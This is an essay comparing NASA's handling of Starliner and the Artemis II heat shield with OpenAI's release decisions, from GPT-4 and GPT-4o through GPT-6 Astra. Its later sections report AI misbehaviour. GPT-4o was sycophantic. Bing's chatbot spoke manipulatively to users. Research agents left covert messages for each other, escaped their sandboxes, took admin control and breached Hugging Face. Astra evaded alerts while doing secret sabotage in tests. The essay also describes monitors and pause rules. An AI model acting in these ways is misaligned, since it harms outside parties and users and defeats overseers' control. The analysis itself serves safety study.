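Isaacman was judging decisions made under a predecessor, and he had flown twice on Crew Dragon. But his main criticisms came from an independent Program Investigation Team. NASA chartered the team in February 2025, and it finished its report that November, before he took office. NASA released the report, more than 300 pages with redactions, on 19 February 2026.

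### Accepting the risk before launch

Starliner steers with small thrusters, most of them on the service module, which it discards before re-entry. Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that these thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them to withstand. NASA accepted that risk for the crewed flight. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes the investigators as writing that NASA did so "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues", and so misjudged how severe the risk was.

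Nobody hid the thruster problem from the people who approved the flight, whereas Marshall had in effect hidden the O-ring constraint from Moore and Aldrich before Challenger. The thruster problem was more like the foam before Columbia, another risk that NASA accepted without understanding it. A manager can properly accept a risk only if somebody can estimate roughly how large it is.

The capsule also leaked helium, the gas that pushes propellant to the thrusters. Leaks appeared before launch, but NASA and Boeing flew anyway. During the mission, seven of the service module's eight helium manifolds leaked. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) reproduces the investigators' list of probable causes: seals made of a material that the oxidiser degraded, and O-rings that fitted badly in their grooves.

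The system for leaving orbit also did not meet NASA's requirement that it keep working after any two failures. The flaw dated from early development, but nobody identified it until preparations for the crewed launch.

NASA had also waived a failure-tolerance requirement for a separate set of thrusters on the crew module, the part that brings the astronauts down. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) questioned that waiver. Congress created the panel in 1968 to give NASA outside advice on safety, and its members had sat in on readiness reviews. The panel could not tell how NASA had reached the decision, and thought the agency had apparently lacked the flight or test data to justify it. The reforms after Columbia were supposed to give every such waiver an owner outside the program, but that system was not working as intended if a panel this close to the process could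 not follow the decision.

The first of three root causes the investigators identified was NASA's hands-off approach to contracting for the service, which left the agency without the detailed knowledge it needed to certify the vehicle with confidence. The second was weak systems engineering at Boeing, which let the thrusters operate outside their qualified range. NASA's sign-off in 2024 depended on what the contractor had certified, as it had in 1986, but the agency knew less about the hardware than it had then.

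The third was that the Commercial Crew Program, the NASA office responsible for Starliner, wanted to keep two providers. Witnesses told the investigators that the program's managers seemed able to succeed only if Starliner launched. NASA and Boeing had also scheduled more than thirty launch attempts. For 41 months of the five years before the flight, the program was within six months of a scheduled launch date.

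The launch date kept slipping to allow technical work, which can look like caution, but the investigators thought that always being close to a launch exhausted people and limited the work they did to reduce risk. This makes sense, because nobody will start a year of thruster tests if launch is always a few months away, even though five years would have been enough time for several such rounds of tests.

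### The approach to the space station

As Starliner neared the station, its software shut down five service-module thrusters. The capsule could no longer move forwards and had poor control of its pitch and yaw. According to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, the crew flew it by hand within 250 metres of the station while the thrusters were test-fired in a planned procedure to recover them. Four of the five came back, and Starliner docked.

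The investigators approved of the decision to keep trying, because backing away or heading straight home could have made the thruster problems worse. They found that the manual flying had not caused the failures. The technical work was still going on in February 2026, but the most likely causes were oxidiser partly vaporising, Teflon parts in the valves deforming and restricting the flow, and the number of firings the guidance system commanded.

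### The decision to bring Starliner home empty

For the first weeks NASA's stated plan, as Commercial Crew Program manager Steve Stich told reporters, was to bring Wilmore and Williams back on Starliner. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* quotes a later criticism of that stance, that working towards proving Starliner was safe for the crew is a different philosophy from treating it as "no-go" to begin with. Both approaches demand evidence of safety, at least on paper, but in the first the return on Starliner is already the plan, and anyone with doubts has to argue against it.

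Engineers spent about two months on ground tests and flight data but could not estimate the chance that more thrusters would fail between undocking and the capsule's deorbit burn. In August NASA decided to keep the astronauts on the station until a Crew Dragon could take them home. Mark Nappi, who ran Boeing's side of the program, told his staff in an email that this was not the decision they had hoped for, but that they would carry it out. OPB's *Boeing faces hard questions about Starliner and its future in space* (2024) quotes the email.

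NASA had launched in June despite much the same uncertainty about the thrusters. It had good reasons to treat that uncertainty differently in August. Five thrusters had just failed with people on board, and the crew had a safer way home. The parts of the test that needed a crew had also ended with docking, so the mission lost little by bringing the capsule back empty. To refuse to launch in June, NASA would have had to delay a late and expensive program again without a current failure to cite as the reason.

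Some people interviewed for the investigation thought shuttle experience had made this harder to see. For most of the shuttle years, a damaged vehicle was the crew's only way home, so managers were used to finding reasons to accept its return. Several leaders of the Starliner mission had that background.

Starliner landed safely in September without its crew. On the way down a thruster in the crew module failed, and the loss of one more would have killed anyone inside. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel wrote that this confirmed the wisdom of the decision to return the capsule empty. However, the failure was in a different set of thrusters from the ones that had worried NASA. The decision would have been sound even if the landing had gone perfectly, because in August NASA could not bound the risk and had an alternative.

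### Two accounts of how NASA handled dissent

In January 2025 the same panel described the whole episode as a success for NASA's safety culture. It said the agency had presumed risk and demanded proof of safety, the technical authorities had had an appropriate voice, and senior leaders had stayed closely engaged.

The investigators interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers, and came to a much harsher view. Some interviewees felt that NASA had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. In a passage that Roberto (2026) reproduces in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, the investigators describe program and Boeing leaders as ready to undock before others thought the technical questions were settled. Staff outside the program, including the technical authorities, felt undervalued or ignored. An intervention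 through NASA's governance system was needed to ensure more analysis before the final decision.

People also stopped arguing because program leaders seemed to have made up their minds. The investigators called this organisational silence. One person remembered colleagues asking, "Why bother?" Another compared opposing the leadership to "pushing a rock uphill". Leaders presented data so optimistically that some listeners thought they were lobbying.

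The meetings were badly run. They had no published agenda, so people went to every one in case it decided how the crew would come home. Technical teams said they had too little time to study the data beforehand. According to interviews quoted in The Independent's *Spacecraft that left astronauts stranded in space was one of Nasa's worst*, there was yelling, and one official said there was no clear way to resolve conflicts between the teams.

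NASA did have such a path, at least in its rules, in the dissent procedure it created after Columbia. An earlier recollection in The Space Review from a NASA official named DeLoach suggests why it helped so little. He said that at one stage there had been nothing to dissent from, because managers were only asking whether people had enough data, and most wanted more work. A formal dissent requires a decision, but for much of that summer the engineers seem to have been objecting to a plan and an attitude, which the procedure does little to address.

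Just after the decision in 2024, NASA officials had given a milder account. Stich called the discussions tense but said he would not describe them as heated. He also said the decision to return the capsule empty had been unanimous. His account may be accurate for the final meetings, since the investigators found that things improved later in the mission, after Boeing changed key people and senior leaders recognised that they should have been more involved. The panel's praise probably applies more to the end of the process than to the beginning.

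The investigators' account of what it was like to object deserves more weight because they asked the people who objected. But it relies on people's memories of a bitter dispute, and the quotations come from the angrier responses. The reforms did help in one important way, by letting the technical authorities get more analysis done before anyone committed the crew to returning on Starliner. They had to fight for that analysis, and it mattered that the astronauts were safe on the station in the meantime.

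### The late "Type A mishap" classification

NASA classifies accidents by their consequences, and Type A is the highest class. An event can qualify as Type A through damage costing $2 million or more, the loss of a crewed vehicle, or an unexpected departure from controlled flight. The 2024 Starliner test exceeded the cost threshold about a hundredfold, and the spacecraft lost control near the station. NASA did not declare a mishap until 19 February 2026, on the investigators' recommendation.

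Isaacman wrote that concern for Starliner's reputation had influenced the original decision not to classify the flight as a Type A mishap. A Type A mishap requires an independent investigation, and without that classification the Commercial Crew Program at first investigated itself.

Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the safety panel, said that a prompt declaration after docking would also have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide on the crew's return. According to NASA, the panel later recommended that the agency require timely declaration of mishaps and of high-visibility close calls, a category for serious events that injure nobody.

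After Starliner's uncrewed test in 2019, NASA said it would designate the flight's anomalies a high-visibility close call. It gave the crewed flight of 2024 no designation. Shuttle managers had likewise declined to call the STS-112 foam loss an anomaly in 2002. In both cases, the program that would suffer from a stricter label had a large say in choosing the label.

NASA accepted the report as final and promised to take corrective action and hold its leaders accountable. Isaacman said that no crew would fly on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the technical causes and fully qualified the propulsion system. He still argued for having two providers, an aim the investigators had named as a source of the trouble. NASA can want a second vehicle and still refuse to fly it yet, but the next program manager will face the same pressure to fly it. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing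 committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* reports that NASA was later reviewing the date of the next flight, which would be uncrewed, while work on the propulsion system continued.

### The damage to Artemis I's heat shield

Artemis I was an uncrewed test of the Orion capsule, which flew around the Moon and returned on 11 December 2022. Orion's heat shield is made of Avcoat, a material designed to char and wear away gradually as it carries off heat. On Artemis I, pieces of the charred layer broke off instead.

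NASA investigated for almost two years. In April 2024 it appointed an independent team to check the data and the agency's conclusions, and by October it had settled on a probable cause. Orion had made a skip entry, in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere and rises again before its final descent. According to NASA, the Avcoat kept producing gas while the capsule was higher up and its exterior was heating less. The material was not porous enough to let the gas out, so pressure built up inside and cracked it.

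In December 2024 NASA announced that Artemis II would use the heat shield it already had. Orion would return on a different path, with a shorter flight between its first dip into the atmosphere and splashdown. Later missions would get an improved shield. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had not yet reviewed the engineering details when NASA made the announcement.

Thiokol's engineers had proposed something similar in 1986, when they asked NASA to keep the joint but fly only in warmer weather. Such a limit can be a sensible way to use imperfect hardware. But it depends heavily on identifying the cause correctly, because a new path protects the crew only if the old path caused the shield to crack.

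### The case against flying and the case for it

Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and a specialist in heat-resistant structures, thought that confidence was unjustified. He had flown on STS-114, the first shuttle mission after the Columbia accident. He objected mainly that NASA could not reliably predict how cracks in the Avcoat would start and grow, so it could not know how the shield would behave on the new path. He also saw signs of the culture that had preceded the two shuttle accidents.

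NASA answered that it had identified the cause through testing and that the new path would reduce the build-up of gas. It added that the Artemis I cabin had stayed at a comfortable temperature, so a crew would have been unharmed. The cabin temperature is better evidence than a safe return alone, because it gives some indication of how much protection was left. Feynman's objection to such margins still applies in part, because the shield behaved in a way its designers did not expect.

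Danny Olivas, another former astronaut and a materials engineer, had taken part in the independent review of the shield. He did not think anyone would choose this shield for a crew, but he came to believe NASA understood the problem well enough to fly. His support carries some weight because he began with serious doubts.

Camarda and Olivas disagreed mainly about how much NASA needed to know, and less about the damage itself. Camarda wanted a model that could predict the failure. Olivas was satisfied with a well-supported cause, a changed reentry path and a safety margin behind the heat shield. Griffin and his objectors had been in a similar position in 2006, but they agreed that the crew could take refuge on the space station if the orbiter was damaged. Orion's crew would have no station to wait on and no other vehicle to come home in on the way back from the Moon.

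### The reviews of January and March 2026

Isaacman took up the dispute within weeks of becoming Administrator. In January 2026 he held a review at which NASA's engineers went through their evidence with outside critics, including Camarda. Afterwards Isaacman favoured flying, but Camarda did not change his mind.

The January review was a real improvement on 1986. The head of the agency heard Camarda, the strongest opponent, in person months before launch. The engineers had to defend their own case, and nobody asked Camarda to prove that the shield would fail. But he was an outsider with no vote, and the decision stayed with the agency head, who was also responsible for getting Artemis II to the Moon.

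Artemis II avoided one of Starliner's main weaknesses. SpaceQ reports that NASA officials stressed in February that the agency owned much of the Moon rocket's design and supervised the subcontractors more directly. NASA therefore had a better chance of understanding the vehicle it was certifying than it had with Starliner.

At the Artemis II flight readiness review, managers paused before the poll so that anyone could object. No one did, and the result on 12 March was "go". The pause was better than the single question that closed the 1986 teleconference because it followed a long public argument. Still, only people taking part in the review could object, and the best-known critic of the heat shield no longer worked for NASA.

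The crew flew around the Moon and came home safely in April. As with Discovery in 2006, one safe flight is weak evidence of who was right. Comparing the shield's actual loss of material with the engineers' preflight forecast would be a better test of Camarda's objection.

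## OpenAI's releases of GPT-4 and GPT-4o

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023 and its successor GPT-4o in May 2024. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. The company has since rewritten its release rules, so these decisions do not show how it would approve a model today. They are still worth comparing with NASA's because people involved have described them, in one case under oath, and OpenAI published a detailed account of the 2025 mistake.

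### A safety board shared by two companies

Microsoft invested in OpenAI and built OpenAI's models into its own products, including the Bing search engine. Microsoft traces the processes of the companies' joint Deployment Safety Board to 2021, well before any outside commitment called for one. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. The review included finding out what the model could do. According to Microsoft, the companies reviewed several frontier models this way, including GPT-4.

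A joint board offers some protection against one company's haste, but both companies stood to gain from a launch, and the board relied on each to submit its plans.

### The test in India

In 2022 Microsoft quietly tested a new version of Bing in India. According to a June 2024 New York Times article reprinted in the NZ Herald, some OpenAI employees believed that it used GPT-4, which was still unreleased. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said in the article that he had heard Microsoft went ahead without the safety board's approval. The board then learned that Bing was acting strangely towards users and, by his account, did nothing to stop a wider release.

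The chatbot certainly misbehaved in the Indian test, months before the public launch. Fortune (2023) quotes its replies to a user named Gupta, including "You are alone and powerless". When he brought up sharing screenshots, it called the idea futile and desperate. In early 2023 the released chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, unsettled a New York Times writer in a similar way. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, responded that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". He may have been right about the lab, but Gupta had already encountered such behaviour in the Indian test. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not initially disclosing the test or what it had learned from it.

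Microsoft disputed Kokotajlo's story in 2024. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model. He added that in early 2023 a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved the first product based on GPT-4.

The denial may no longer hold. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. The investigation found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft proceeded without clearance. Madhyamam adds that Microsoft then confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. This account of Microsoft's confirmation comes from one regional outlet, so it deserves some caution.

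Even if the test did use GPT-4, it is unclear what obligations Microsoft had to the board. Shaw referred to a predecessor of the board, although Microsoft also says the board's processes date back to 2021. The rules in force in 2022 may have been looser than later described. Shaw's claim about the 2023 approval is also compatible with Kokotajlo's complaint, since reviewers could have known about the reports from India and approved the launch anyway.

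OpenAI seems to have had doubts about that launch as well. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing. If the reports are right, Microsoft went ahead despite its supplier's objection, whereas Challenger's supplier withdrew its objection the night before launch after the customer challenged it.

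### Disputed statements about approvals

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered to the directors of a nonprofit, who could dismiss him and therefore needed to know what the safety board had approved. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, he told them in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one of them. Altman also failed to tell the directors about the test in India. Madhyamam reports that another director, Tasha McCauley, heard about the test informally, after a meeting at which he had not mentioned it.

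The most direct testimony comes from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time. In May 2026, a court in Oakland saw her video deposition in a lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI by Elon Musk, an early backer of the company. According to Futurism's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, she said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

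KultureGeek's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. It says Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then the head of legal affairs, and found his account did not match Altman's. Neither outlet reports whether the board later reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. Her testimony is therefore good evidence of what Altman told her, but it does not establish that the model was released without a review.

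Murati testified under oath about the launch she had been preparing, and Kwon could confirm or deny what she described. She now runs a competing company, and in 2023 she publicly supported Altman's return after the directors dismissed him. Musk also owns a competitor. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Toner and others to attack Altman's credibility.

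Under cross-examination, Altman said he believed he was trustworthy. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), when asked whether he always told the truth, he said there had surely been times in his life when he did not. The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, and according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), Musk planned to appeal. The verdict does not settle what happened with the safety board, because the lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission.

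If Toner's and Murati's accounts are accurate, communication broke down at a different point at OpenAI than at NASA in 1986. Mulloy and Reinartz kept Thiokol's objections from the managers above them. OpenAI's chief executive allegedly knew the status of the approvals but misinformed a senior colleague and the directors about it. Better reporting to the chief executive, roughly the Rogers Commission's remedy for NASA, would not have helped.

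The two episodes also raise the question of when a review applies, because a company can avoid even a strict review if the people who want to launch decide which launches need one. They could call a trial in one country a test instead of a release, or call GPT-4 Turbo a variant of a model that the board had already seen. Shuttle managers had similar discretion in 2002, when they recorded a loss of foam as an "action" instead of an "anomaly".

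### Changes after GPT-4

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Only one of the four directors who had removed him kept a seat. Fortune (2024) reports that Toner later said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and in some cases lied outright. She denied that a technical breakthrough had frightened the directors into acting.

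In October 2023, shortly before Altman's dismissal, OpenAI announced a preparedness team to measure catastrophic risks with numbers and evidence. In 2024 the company set up the board's Safety and Security Committee. Altman was initially a member but left the same year.

Fortune (2025) describes a later agreement on the committee between OpenAI and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the board of the business. He may attend all of the business board's meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions. This access would have helped Toner and McCauley if management had told the business board the truth. Kolter still depends on what management chooses to report, just as Moore depended on what Level III presented.

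### One week of tests for GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the new preparedness rules. These called for human evaluators, including biologists with postdoctoral training, and for outside auditors if the risks were high enough. A July 2024 Washington Post report, republished in the Sun Journal, describes what happened.

Three people familiar with the work said that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry because OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. Testers then fitted the evaluations into a single week, although employees complained. One of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

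OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, and had held back some multimedia features for more safety work.

A member of the preparedness team, who spoke anonymously, acknowledged that the tests took place in one week and called the timing "squeezed", but said that a week had been enough. The team had rehearsed for several weeks so that it could start as soon as it had the model. It had lined up evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

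The two sides agree that testing took a week but disagree about whether that was enough. Nobody in the article claims that GPT-4o was dangerous, and even the critics had expected it to pass. The launch party shows only that managers expected this too. The schedule is stronger evidence, because OpenAI set the release date first and had to fit the tests into the time left. The team warned the Safety Advisory Group, which advises OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have little time to study the results.

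A week may be enough to run well-prepared tests, but it leaves little time to follow up an odd result. The fallback plan partly solved this problem, because the team could reject the newest version without asking anyone to move the launch date. NASA had a similar advantage in August 2024, when the Starliner crew could wait for another spacecraft. But the plan applied if the results were alarming, and if they were merely unclear, the launch would probably have gone ahead.

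Jan Leike, who had helped lead another OpenAI safety team, resigned within days of the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a former research engineer, also complained that safety work was rushed, but he had left in February and so did not see these tests.

Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future. The company also promised to stop asking departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, after reports that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused to sign and was prepared to give up about $1.7 million. Because of these agreements, the public record of objections inside OpenAI before mid-2024 is probably incomplete.

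### The sycophantic update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o markedly sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users even when honesty or good sense called for a different answer. OpenAI said the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged a risk to mental health. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

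OpenAI published two explanations of GPT-4o's sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on 29 April, attributed it to too much attention to short-term feedback in training, and did not mention that anyone had noticed a problem beforehand. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), posted on 2 May, also described the release decision. The developer Simon Willison called the first post "relatively thin". Willison (2025) compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

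The sycophancy came from the last stage of training. In this stage, OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal favoured agreeable answers. Together with the update's other changes, it weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately.

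The combined model then went through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on prepared datasets | Generally good |
| Hands-on expert testing | How the model behaves in ordinary use | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, and questions on subjects such as suicide | They included no measure of sycophancy |
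| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage when a small number of users try the new version | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work was yet part of the release process. OpenAI also tested for deception and false statements, but mostly to track general progress, not to block a launch.

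The expert testers did not name sycophancy either, and some of them worried more about a change in tone and style. OpenAI therefore had to choose between good results on its measurements and what it called "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and a week later it described the decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a particularly poor way to address the testers' concerns. It showed whether people liked the new version, and people tend to like a model that agrees with them. It also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of ratings that the update had trained the model to improve. A good result was therefore likely whether the model had become more helpful or only more flattering. Testing more users would have measured their approval more precisely, but it would not have shown which of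 these changes had occurred.

### The withdrawal and the new launch rules

OpenAI watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because a sudden switch could have caused new faults.

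The May post then set out changes to the launch rules:

- OpenAI would formally treat problems of behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch.
- It would block a launch on indirect measurements or on qualitative signs, even when the A/B test looked good.
- Hands-on testing would carry more weight in the final decision, and tests for sycophancy would join the release process.
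- For some updates, volunteers would try the model first and report back.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

The second rule matters most for the burden of proof, because it lets a tester stop a launch without first producing a number. But OpenAI did not specify how strong a doubt must be, or who would decide whether it was strong enough. A chief executive who wants to launch can therefore follow the rule and still judge the testers' doubts too weak.

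### Comparison with Boisjoly's objection

Boisjoly could not quantify his worry that a cold O-ring would seal too slowly, and Thiokol's managers relied instead on a test of how much rubber a ring could lose and still seal. At OpenAI, the testers had an impression of how the model behaved, and managers responded with figures on how much users liked the model. In both cases the objectors had no numbers, and the managers relied on numbers that didn't measure what the objectors were worried about.

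The comparison with Challenger is limited because OpenAI's managers overlooked a vaguer warning. The testers said that something felt off, and OpenAI's account does not report that any of them asked for a delay. Boisjoly knew the joint closely, explained how it could fail and argued against the launch, but Thiokol's managers rejected his warning that the crew's lives were at risk.

The hint in the testers' doubts is also easier to see now than it was before the launch. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, and it has not disclosed how often testers felt uneasy about a version that turned out well. Counting only the update that failed would repeat the mistake of plotting only the flights with damaged O-rings. If testers have such doubts about nearly every version, their doubts in April 2025 carried little information, and a rule that blocked a launch whenever testers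 had doubts would block almost every launch. OpenAI could find out by recording testers' doubts before each launch and comparing them with how the version turned out.

There is also less evidence about the sycophantic GPT-4o update than about the Challenger launch. A commission with access to both NASA and Morton Thiokol questioned Boisjoly and his managers in public. The account of the update comes from OpenAI, which made the decision to release it, and the testers have not given their own version.

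The biggest difference from Challenger is that OpenAI could withdraw its update. It ran the model on its own computers, saw the trouble within two days and restored the old version on the fourth and fifth days after the rollout began. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and its managers had no way to recall it. It is therefore more reasonable to release a chatbot update on uncertain evidence than to launch a rocket that way, provided somebody is watching for the right fault. But withdrawing the update could not undo earlier conversations with the model, including any in which it encouraged someone to act on a bad impulse.

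## OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

In 2025 OpenAI could undo a bad release by restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. In July 2026 its models did serious harm during internal tests. Most of the harm came from a model OpenAI never meant to release, so it had no release to withdraw. Over the next ten weeks the company paused part of its research, released GPT-6 Astra under new safeguards, and decided not to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

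### A breach during testing

The trouble arose in ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be sealed off from the internet, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model did most of the damage, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part.

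Agents, copies of a model working on tasks with software tools, began leaving messages for each other on an internal service that supplied software packages. They used flaws in that service to reach the internet and looked for answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

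OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the package service had crashed, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and blocked the routes they had found.
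- On 7 July, the cyber tests resumed. The next day agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some could have prompted an earlier response.

The early July repair resembles Marshall's reasoning in 1985, when Mulloy's team traced a failed nozzle seal to one weak leak check and kept flying. In both cases people fixed the cause they had found without working out what else the failure implied. As at NASA, important information also did not reach senior leaders. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or grasp the significance of the agents' messages.

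A stricter release gate would not have prevented the breach. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development only for models designated Critical. OpenAI had not yet designated any model Critical, and nobody planned to release the research model. The breach happened during the kind of test OpenAI runs to decide what safeguards a release will need, so the harm came from the first step of the gate. Unlike a shuttle motor on a test stand, which endangered only the people near it, an agent on the internet could reach another company's servers.

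OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but it did not run them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring after studying this incident. Most of the account comes from the company, although two outside research groups examined the models' behaviour separately. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review, as OpenAI (2026) announced in July.

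### The August pauses

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case what could resume. Its decisions about Astra followed within weeks:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and pauses internal work on the model that does not meet new security controls |
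| 18 August | Discloses a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarts the large run |
| 1 September | Designates Astra as Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Begins the release |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains the first decision. Based on expert assessments and the previous few days' test results, the company concluded one night that it could not rule out Critical ability, and it announced the restrictions the next day. OpenAI stopped some of the work on Astra in August 2026 because of the kind of unquantified doubt that had not stopped Challenger's launch.

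OpenAI emphasised that Astra played no part in the Hugging Face attack. That claim is narrow, because on 19 July a different research model from Astra's family, with different later-stage training, gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

Smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reports. OpenAI later cited the pause as an example of its commitment to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. But OpenAI itself judges when that condition applies, and it also judged on 28 August that the new requirements were in place and the large run could restart.

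OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a stricter rule for work already under way. If monitoring indicates that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had applied to the alert of 27 June, the on-call staff would have needed proof that it was false to let the run continue.

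The rule applies only to alerts with the highest priority, which page the security team. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which staff told the model to carry out secret sabotage during ordinary coding work. In some of these tests, Astra avoided triggering an alert at that level.

### What the Critical level required

The framework rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. When OpenAI announced the designation, it described Astra's ability in terms close to the first condition.

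The best evidence came from tests on widely used, well-protected software. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas about where to look. After 29 hours it broke through a browser's defences, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra broke through the public version's defences after another 12 hours. In a separate test, it needed less than 12 hours to take over a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

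Other results were less clear. Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of attacks on known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of them had appeared in the model's training. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI applied the Critical label, which was the more cautious choice because it brought stricter duties. It could have argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems, and that Irregular's result counted against the label.

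Those duties covered internal use as well as release. OpenAI encrypted stored versions of Astra and monitored every use of the model with tools. It also introduced a gate for internal deployment, a kind of check that was missing in July. Astra models had to pass new alignment tests before staff could use them widely as coding agents.

For the public launch, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient. Both used an internal Safeguards Report. This procedure follows the framework, but OpenAI had already announced on 18 August that it needed an approach that went beyond it. OpenAI therefore reviewed Astra under a procedure it was preparing to replace, with several extra requirements added over the summer.

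### The case for releasing Astra

OpenAI had to address the danger that attackers might misuse Astra and the danger that Astra might attack something without being told to. On misuse, the company reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of cyber requests designed to get around its training, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.

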